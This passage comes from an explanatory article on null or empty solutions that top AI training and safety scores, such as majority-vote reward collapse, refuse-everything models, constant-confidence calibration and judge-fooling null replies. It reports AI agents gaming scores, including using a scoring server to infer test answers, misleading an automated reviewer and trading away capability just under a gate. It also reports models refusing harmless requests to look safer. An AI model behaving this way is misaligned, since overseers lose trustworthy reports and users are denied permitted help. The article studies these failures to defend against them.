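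If α were 1, a student that was certain of "yes" for every question would have zero loss. At 0.75, the weak labels still affect the loss, but a student can get stuck answering "yes". Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on every question, and we round at 0.5. Its rounded answer is then always 1, so the effective target is at least 0.75, even where the weak label is a definite "no", and the loss would not pull any of its predictions below 0.5.

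The method prevents this by choosing the rounding threshold separately for each batch of examples, so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it. If a student leans towards "yes" on every example, its target is then at most 0.25 on the half where it leans least. Gradually increasing α probably helps too, because it gives the weak labels time to separate the two classes before the student's own answers dominate.

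This balancing had little effect in most settings but significantly improved results in a few. Simpler losses that only pushed the student's probabilities away from 0.5 gave poor results without balancing, or when one class was much more common than the other.

Across 22 language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement on the much smaller GPT-2 models, with the loss's weight reduced to 0.2.

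### When the true answers are nearly all the same

Normalising contrast pairs and balancing each batch both exclude constant answers by assuming that the true answers are mixed. If every claim in a dataset is correct, the "Yes" version is always true, and subtracting the averages can remove information about truth along with information about the last word. If one command in a batch of 100 is malicious, a threshold that marks half of them as malicious is wrong about at least 49. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* recommends estimating the right share from the weak model's predictions in such cases, which works only as well as the weak model can estimate that share.

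Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that trained on them had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained only on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

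On mathematics, probes trained without labels did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced, as the argument above predicts. But when every solution was wrong, they did as well as with a balanced set or better. Normalisation should have removed the truth signal in both cases, so the explanation is incomplete.

Canavan and colleagues also repeated the planted-distractor test with a wider range of methods, including one related to ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels. Indicating in the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation generally lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because the model represents these features less prominently. With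 a prompt about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced predictions that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

Another test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be much less confident about the political judgements. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% means equal confidence on both. Every method they tested that used no labels for the task itself stayed below 60%. Combining several probes, or adding some easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but not reliably.

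They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and some of the datasets are artificial. Their main warning is that failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against. A probe that had learned political leaning might then look the same as one that had learned the truth.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Some developers use a model's agreement with itself as a reward in reinforcement learning. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, took the most common final answer as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that matched it. The average reward is then simply the share of the most common answer:

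| Behaviour | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer 60% of the time, scattered errors | 60% | 0.6 |
| Always the correct answer | 100% | 1 |
| One wrong answer per problem, always the same | 0% | 1 |
| "0" for every problem | close to 0% | 1 |

Perfect reasoning ties with answering "0" to everything, and "0" is much easier to learn.

At first, the model's accuracy on new problems roughly doubled, and on two of the three training sets it matched the accuracy from training with true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model was now writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

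The text before the answer can still make sense. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes an example in which the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives "0" as its final answer and receives the full reward. This may explain why, in *Co-rewarding* (2025), the collapse hardly affected a model's scores on other tasks.

Rewards for confidence train a model to be as certain as possible of each next word. A model can maximise them by writing the same text for every input, as long as it writes that text with certainty. When training with these rewards collapsed, it did more damage to the model's performance on other tasks.

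A model can also settle on a different wrong answer for each problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that were too hard for it, so almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. Agreement rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop that causes this, in which rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common in the next round, which makes the majority larger. Wrong majorities also become much more frequent as problems get harder.

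Many of the repairs make the empty answer harder to reach without lowering its reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the final answer's words from the training update, so the model learns only from the reasoning before them. A model that always answered "0" would still get the full reward, but training can no longer directly make "0" more likely. The collapse didn't occur in the paper's experiments. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for majority voting at its best checkpoint and 43.9% for training with true answers.

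*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) withholds positive rewards unless one answer has a clear lead. This should reduce the harm from narrow, unreliable majorities, but a unanimous "0" would still be rewarded. *Co-rewarding*'s method includes a test of whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased, and a unanimous "0" would pass that too.

Fixes that use outside information can lower the reward itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass a check with external tools, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains a limited number of true answers for the problems where a wrong label would distort training most. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), consensus gives no independent guarantee of correctness, and safeguards that rely on the model's own answers don't change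 that.

The reward is still more useful than its maximum suggests. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) measured the training updates on five models and found that training on majority answers changed a model in almost the same direction as training on true answers, even though many of the majority answers were wrong. Each update combines many problems, and the effects of the wrong answers were in unrelated directions, so they largely cancelled out. The two kinds of training had similar directions at every checkpoint examined, though training on true answers still gave better final results.

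Wilson's result is compatible with the collapses. Errors cancel only while they differ from problem to problem, and answering "0" to everything repeats the same error. So the early gains are probably real, but it is hard to know when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest watching accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, which would show the collapse as soon as it began. Nobody can assemble such a set for problems that people can't solve, which are the main reason for training without labels.

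## Automated searches for training methods that raise safety scores

Developers can measure some faults directly by giving a model test questions or having another model grade its replies. Anthropic has begun to let AI agents search for training methods that improve these scores. A team of agents can try 150 methods in two days. If empty outputs maximise a score, the team is far more likely to find them than the search used with the robots' question-choosing formula, which was too weak to do so.

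### Useless models with perfect safety scores

If a safety score counts how many harmful requests a model refuses, a model that refuses every request gets the maximum. If the score penalises false statements, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything gets the maximum. Both replies are null outputs, because the model could give them without reading the question.

A model can also get a perfect calibration score by always stating the same confidence. *Calibration error* measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. We group its answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, all its answers fall in one group and the error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong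 ones.

A second model is right on 90% of the easier half of the questions and 30% of the harder half. It distinguishes the two halves but exaggerates the difference, giving a confidence of 95% on the easier questions and 25% on the harder ones.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "60%" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
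| "95%" or "25%" | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The third column counts ties as half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The useless model ranks first only on calibration error.

In 2022, Anthropic described early assistants that often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasion. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), safety training still often makes models reject harmless requests that look unsafe, even when the training labels are correct. Some fixes for this over-refusal train the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more clearly, and others adjust its activations.

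### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat responses, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking computer programs.

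The score was again the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means performing as well as a model trained on true labels. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, without the true labels, and shared their findings and code with each other. Each agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and achieved a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR.

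The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods.

A fairer test is whether the methods work on tasks the agents did not design them for. The researchers applied two methods selected from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human-tuned result. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code.

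The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline the results "vanished in production". That is fair for the method tested, but that method may not have been the best. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely, by asking only for a single-letter choice.

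One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, itself maximises a score that has useless solutions. It starts with contrast-consistent search, whose loss can't tell truth from any other yes-or-no feature. After some training on weak labels, it adjusts the student to maximise the average of

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

over pairs of responses without labels. Here p is the probability the student gives to the first response being better, and p′ is the same probability after the two responses swap places. A student that always chooses the first response has p = p′ = 1 and scores 0. But one that always chooses the longer response has p = 1 and p′ = 0, or the reverse, and gets the maximum of 1. The weak labels probably kept the method away from such rules, since it uses them both to choose which direction of the probe means "better" and to train the student before this step.

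### High scores that ignored the teacher

Wen and colleagues ran the main search only on the chat task. The agents had found ways to score well on mathematics and code "without leveraging weak supervision or strong model latent capabilities at all".

On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer. If the teacher is 60% accurate, training on true labels gives 90%, and the agent's rule is right 87% of the time, the PGR is 0.9. But the rule would be just as accurate if the teacher had labelled everything at random. It may be a good way to mark these solutions, but we learn nothing from it about supervising a stronger model, which was the study's purpose.

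On code, agents wrote their own tests and ran the programs against them, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. The researchers had collected programs from several language models so that the style of any one model would matter less. This allowed another shortcut, in which an agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them and which groups were more often correct.

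These shortcuts also passed the out-of-distribution tests, which used competition problems for mathematics and harder problems for code. This is probably because the problems were new but the solutions had the same patterns. If the most common answer is usually right for both sets of problems, the second set can't expose a rule that relies on that answer.

This objection applies less to the transfer results of 0.94 and 0.47, because the agents developed those methods on chat responses, where neither shortcut exists. The methods could still rely on some pattern that all three datasets share.

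None of the researchers had predicted the shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Some agents also used the scoring server to work out some of the test answers. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and that people need to inspect the methods as well as the results.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to faults in a model's behaviour. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

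Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The baseline is the model's score before this training. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, as with the multiplied rewards in red-teaming.

Using several benchmarks matters because gains on one may not carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 11.9%.

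In the main runs, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones.

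A geometric mean does not rule out an empty solution that scores well on every benchmark. A model that refuses everything would close the whole gap on any set of benchmarks that only count harmful replies. Some benchmarks include a safeguard, such as one for hallucination that also checks whether the reply is useful. One of the human proposals for reducing deception included a check that the model didn't hedge more, because a model that stops stating beliefs would look safer without being more honest.

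The suite for a failure called "concealing uncertainty" includes calibration error, so always stating the same well-chosen confidence could close the whole gap on that benchmark. The geometric mean rises above zero only if the other two benchmarks also improve, which makes the trick less useful, but a method could still combine it with real improvements elsewhere.

### What the capability gate lets through

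To exclude methods that damage the model, Chen and colleagues added a *gate*, a pass-or-fail test that disqualifies a method whatever its main score. It used 300 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts whose instructions a program can check. A model that refused everything would fail badly on the mathematics and the instructions. But no part of the gate measures the model's confidence, so it would not detect a model whose confidence never changes.

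The gate rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lies entirely below the original model's. Suppose the original model follows the instructions in 70% of 200 prompts. Its interval extends about 6 points either side, and the trained model's about 7, so the intervals separate only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. A standard test of the difference at the same confidence level would detect a drop of about 9 points here, and comparing the two models prompt by prompt could detect even smaller drops.

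Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods. For five of them, the score dropped by 9.5 to 12.0 points, so the model failed on 19 to 24 more of the 200 prompts. Each drop was small enough to pass the gate, but if training had no effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The true probability is higher because the runs share prompts and some of the original models, but a real loss is still a much more likely explanation than chance.

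The other abilities held up better. General knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven, although the mathematics score fell by 10.0 points for the method that reduced reward hacking.

Instruction-following may have suffered most because many of these failures involve extra text in a prompt, such as a bribe to give a false answer. According to the agents' write-up of a deception method, training a model to ignore such text can teach it to ignore all added text, including legitimate instructions. The method included examples meant to prevent this, but deception was still among the five failures with the largest drops.

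The gate may also have encouraged losses of ability just below its threshold. The search keeps the method with the highest safety score among those that pass, so if giving up some ability improves the score, a method scores best by giving up as much as the gate allows. One agent's note in the shared literature survey describes a technique as an easy way to "buy back capability margin", which suggests that the agent treated the margin as ability it could trade for a higher score.

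Anthropic's public summary says the fixes improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong given the results for instructions. The original abstract also described the methods as "preserving general capability". A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), changes this to "largely preserving", which fits the evidence better.

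The reported methods still produce models that are useful for most purposes, even after a loss of 10 points on instruction following, and the gate would have excluded a model that had stopped answering. But the results show that some of the gain in safety probably came with a loss of other abilities, and that a model can pass this gate despite such a loss.

### Refusing more to look safer

The capability tests contain few requests that look dangerous. A model could pass them and still refuse any question that mentioned a knife or a medicine, so some of the experiments added a gate against over-refusal.

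The clearest evidence that it was needed comes from three teams that each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark. On two of the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues compared the methods that this gate rejected with those it accepted:

| Benchmark | Gap closed by rejected methods | Gap closed by accepted methods |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.1% | 28.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.2% | 43.1% |

In the most extreme case, the search found a method whose trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required 58%. Without the gate, this method could have ranked first on the leaderboard even though its model refused almost everything.

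Each team's winning method passed the gate and improved on its own benchmark, but its average change on the other measures in the jailbreak suite was within 0.03 of zero.

Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on larger models, GLM-4 with 32 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Twelve agents worked on each model. The searches used Petri instead of benchmarks. In Petri, one AI model holds adversarial conversations with the model under test and another grades the behaviour. Each audit had 548 conversations and rated ten kinds of fault.

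An ordinary geometric mean would be zero if even one kind of fault didn't improve, so they changed the formula to

(number of faults improved / 10) × geometric mean of the gaps closed for those faults.

This means a method's score can fall when it makes a small improvement on another fault. Suppose a method closes half the gap for nine faults and leaves the tenth unchanged. Its score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If it also closed 1% of the tenth gap, its score would fall to 34%, because the geometric mean would now include that 1%. The method would have to close more than 17% of the tenth gap to score above 45%.

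A separate gate rejected methods that made any fault significantly worse, but methods that made one slightly worse could pass. There is little sign that the agents exploited this, since nine of the ten best accepted models in the GLM search improved on all ten faults. The winner closed only 9.4% of the gap for helping with harmful tasks, and under the formula, making that fault slightly worse instead would have lowered the winner's score only from 21.6 to 21.4.

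Over-refusal was by far the most common reason for rejection:

| | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Rejected by any gate | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Highest score accepted | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Highest score rejected | 48.0 | 54.4 |

In both searches, every rejected model that outscored the winner failed the over-refusal gate. The four highest-scoring Qwen models had also become worse at school mathematics.

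These rejected models weren't necessarily close to refusing everything. The GLM model that scored 48.0 had an average over-refusal rating of 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, above the gate's limit of 1.02. It may have been safer in some ways as well as less helpful. The audit score can't distinguish greater safety from lower helpfulness, because a model that declines to answer also avoids deceiving or flattering the user.

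The over-refusal gate compares each model with the original, so it allows any over-refusal that was there before training. It also allows a small increase if the measurement is uncertain enough. The winning GLM model passed with a rating of 1.05, slightly above the limit, because its confidence interval just reached the limit. The ratings came from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores, with no separate set of ordinary requests, so a model that had become overcautious in everyday use might have passed.

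### Hidden benchmarks and audits

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents from reading one benchmark, which tested the same kind of failure in a different setting. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to test further. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

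This is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the visible benchmarks. But a hidden benchmark can't help detect an empty solution that also scores well on it. The hidden benchmark for jailbreaks was StrongREJECT, on which refusing more raised the score. So for jailbreaks, only the gates can provide evidence that a method did more than make the model refuse.

Petri provided a further check in conversations of one, three and five turns, and played no part in choosing the methods for the main runs. The trained models did better than the original ones in almost every comparison. However, the jailbreak audit can have a similar weakness, because the auditing model makes a clearly harmful request and a clear refusal gets the best rating. Under the instructions, over-refusal of harmless requests should not be rewarded, but a conversation that contains only a harmful request can't show whether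 a model over-refuses.

Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better audits. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with ratings from 1 (safest) to 10:

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

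Almost all the improvement came from moving up to the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, a method with a small positive score was significantly worse than no training. Chen and colleagues caution that they tested only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to show whether the benefit levels off. The small models may also have been near the limit of what they could learn in 30 minutes.

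In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

That is impressive, but the comparison probably favours the agent because it used this audit to select its model. Checks excluded models that refused more harmless requests or showed more awareness of being tested. The awareness check matters because a model that behaves well only in what looks like a test could get a perfect audit score without being any safer in use.

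### Cheating and honest optimisation

After each run in the main study, another model checked the agents' work and reasoning for signs of cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents had copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

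The low rate is reassuring about the agents' conduct, but an agent can follow every rule and still find a vacuous solution, such as raising the score by refusing more. In the two searches on larger models, 20% and 37% of the trained models failed the over-refusal gate, and a monitor that looks only for broken rules would not catch these failures.

Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder to raise its score could manipulate the evaluation or select favourable runs. Anthropic says the monitor is helped by the fact that the agents tend to mention misbehaviour in their reasoning, which future models may not do.

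The researchers' measurements were also limited. The gate covers only knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so a method could have damaged other abilities. Benchmarks and audits only approximate behaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

These limits also affect an argument about which alignment research is safe to automate. According to Chen and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because their errors may go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues consider their own tasks safer, since they test fixes on benchmarks instead of relying on human judgement. This makes it harder for an agent to succeed with an argument that is merely persuasive.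 But people still choose the benchmarks and gates, and they have to notice in advance that a model could score well by refusing.

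## Checks that expose a vacuous solution before a tool is used

A fast automated search leaves little time to notice that an empty solution scores highest, so it's better to check for one first. Algebra alone was enough to find the zero reward, the question with identical options and the probe that reads any yes-or-no feature. Trying null outputs exposed rationales that restate an answer, and comparison with a random network showed that accurate feature descriptions need not reflect anything a model has learned. Researchers found other faults only when they planted a distraction such as "Banana" or "Shed", read what a long search had produced, or tried a method on a benchmark it hadn't been tuned for.

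The table lists the cheapest check that would catch each case, along with a plausible test that would miss it.

| Case | How researchers found it | Cheapest check that catches it | Test that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Algebra | Write down the maximum | More demonstrations |
| Identical options | Algebra | Write down the maximum | Watching the robot learn |
| Any yes-or-no feature read as truth | Algebra, then planted words | Write down the maximum | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
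| "Any text" as a neuron's label | Small worked example | Submit the label | Showing people the top inputs |
| Rationale that restates the answer | Null outputs | Submit the answer alone | Human ratings |
| Padded attacks | Training generators on the score | Pad a known attack | Attack success rate |
| One answer to every problem | Long training | Submit a constant answer | Accuracy early in training |
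| Refusing everything | Harmless requests | Submit a constant refusal | A hidden jailbreak benchmark |
| Word features in an untrained network | Random network | Randomise the model | Average accuracy of descriptions |
| Most common answer used as the label | Reading the agents' methods | Shuffle the teacher's labels | Harder problems of the same kind |
| Digit coded in one pixel | A second predictor | Train a predictor on random pixels | Retraining on the chosen pixels |
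| Method that fits one benchmark | Transfer to two others | Use a held-out task | Repeating the same benchmark |

Eight of the twelve cases need no training run. The tests in the last column are mostly sensible, but an empty output can do well on them for the same reason it does well on the score.

### A procedure in order of cost

Suppose we want a tool that summarises an AI coding agent's log in at most 100 words, so that a supervisor can decide whether to inspect the work. To score a summary, we give it to another model, the reader, which answers 20 yes-or-no questions about the log, such as whether the agent deleted a file or used a password. The score is the share of right answers. On average, the right answer is "yes" for 2 questions and "no" for 18. The numbers are invented.

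We first write down the maximum score, 1, and ask which outputs reach it. If nothing notable happened in a log, every right answer is "no", so the sentence "The agent did nothing unusual" gets a perfect score. This check takes a few minutes and shows that uninformative outputs will score well whenever the events we care about are rare.

Next we submit null outputs: a constant sentence, random words, a piece of the input and a restated answer, which here is the agent's own closing message. We also need an output that we know is good, to see how much higher than the null outputs a tool could score, so someone writes careful summaries by hand. On average, the summaries include 1.6 of the 2 real events and wrongly suggest 0.4 others.

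| Summary | Share of answers right | Average of the "yes" and "no" shares |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent did nothing unusual" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Agent's closing message, "All tests pass" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Random words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First 100 words of the log | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Careful summary | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Careful summary, half its events deleted | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Careful summary, 2 invented events added | 0.86 | 0.83 |
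| Careful summary of a different log | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The constant sentence scores only 0.06 below the careful summary. One repair is to compute accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" questions, then average the two. A summary that denies everything then scores 0.50, and so does one that reports every possible event.

The third step is to damage a good output by deleting real events and, separately, by adding invented ones, as the label-deletion tests for neuron descriptions do. Both scores fall in each case, but the repaired score, known as balanced accuracy, falls by 0.20 for the deletions and only 0.06 for the inventions. Oikarinen and colleagues found that balanced accuracy fails their extra-labels test, falling for only 54% of real neurons. The problem is again rarity, since with 2 real events among 2,000 questions, two invented events would lower balanced accuracy by just 0.0005.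 We can accept balanced accuracy when there are 2 events in 20 questions, but for much rarer events we should use F1, which passed both tests.

The fourth check is to randomise the tool's input. For a tool that explains a model, we would randomise the model's weights or its training labels. Here we pair each summary with the wrong log, and the repaired score drops to 0.50 if all the events are equally common. If nearly every agent edits a configuration file, the wrong summaries will score above 0.50, and the excess measures how much of the score comes from what all logs have in common. Under the original score, wrong summaries get 0.82 and the constant sentence gets 0.90, so someone who tested only wrong summaries would have underestimated the problem.

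Once we have a working tool, we can test it by planting an irrelevant feature, such as the line "Great progress today!", in a random half of the logs. Suppose the tool matched the careful summaries before, but now reports an average of 1.0 real events in those logs instead of 1.6. Its score there falls from 0.89 to 0.74, and we've learned that a cheerful tone makes it miss events.

The sixth step is to optimise much harder than we plan to and read the results. Suppose we intended to generate 10 summaries for each log and keep the best. We generate 10,000 instead, and the winners score 0.99. They are lists like "Files deleted: no. Password used: yes." that answer the 20 questions and leave out everything else, including an email that the agent sent to a customer. We could have predicted this when we wrote down the maximum, but we missed it. We fix it by writing new questions for each log after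 the summary is finished.

A test of the tool's real purpose is worth running only after these checks. We hide sabotage in 20 of 40 new logs and ask supervisors which ones they would inspect. Supervisors who read the summaries judge 31 of the 40 correctly, but another group judges 29 correctly from just the first 100 words of each log, so the score of 31 is weak evidence that the summaries help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null comparison.

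### Constant answers on judged benchmarks

A check with null outputs can miss a flaw if the outputs are too simple. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the request, on three benchmarks where GPT-4 judges the replies. One of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Constant replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. A constant reply designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing won 76.8%, and adding a prefix found by automated search raised this to 86.5%. The best verified entry from a real model at the time won 57.5%. The search used instructions from another dataset, so keeping the benchmark's own instructions secret would not have helped.

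A developer who had tried only the first kind of constant would have concluded that the judge was safe. Models can also learn such replies during training, without anyone designing them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges used as reward models accepted near-empty replies, such as a single punctuation mark or a phrase that only introduces a solution. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the false acceptance rate was as high as 80–90%, and one model trained against such a judge came to write little besides these replies. Training the judge on additional data reduced the problem significantly.

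For an agent, the simplest null output is to do nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tried this on τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. An agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Some tasks should end with no change to the database, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the scorer passed inaction as well as correct refusals. An agent that output all the data it had scored slightly higher, at 40% and 9.6%.

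Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a worse case in their own benchmark, where agents collect and clean trade records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. Invented records with a good report scored 0.987, the same as correct records, whereas pairing correct records with a contradictory report lowered the score by 0.398. The scorer included two gates, but it graded the agent's account of its work without checking the records against the true ones.

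Zhang and colleagues repaired the score by computing F1 against the true records. This change alone left seven models tied, because the software around them handled retries, duplicates and submission. When the researchers also let the models make those decisions, the scores of eight models spread out between 0 and 0.974.

Reading a few transcripts is sometimes enough to expose a vacuous solution. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter, stopped without writing anything and received full credit. The agent hadn't tried to exploit the benchmark, so a monitor looking for cheating would have had nothing to flag.

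### Randomised models and labels

Randomisation tests for explanations go back to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, working from the output layer back towards the input. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

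Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps after the model's weights were randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this check. The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model, so that output counts as null for this purpose. Visual inspection was unreliable. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the correlation between the map's signed values and the original ones had dropped to about zero.

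The randomisation test rewards a method whose maps change a lot when the model is randomised, so it can also reward empty outputs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score highest, or very nearly, under the usual measure of similarity. Running a method twice on the same network would expose maps that are truly random, but not gradients, which come out the same each time even though their statistics resemble noise.

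Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation of the network's upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layers on top can make the lake affect the output. When they hid parts of images to see which parts changed the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods that had passed the randomisation test. The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation, which had previously failed the test, now passed.

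These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they don't justify using a method whose output really is the same for every model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes roughly this position, calling the two tests necessary but not sufficient because a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

Recent studies have adapted the idea. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, compares each explanation with those from five randomised models, to detect explanations that do not depend on the model, and with the raw input, to detect explanations that copy it. The choice of statistic matters because most values in these explanations are close to zero, which a rank correlation would have counted as agreement.

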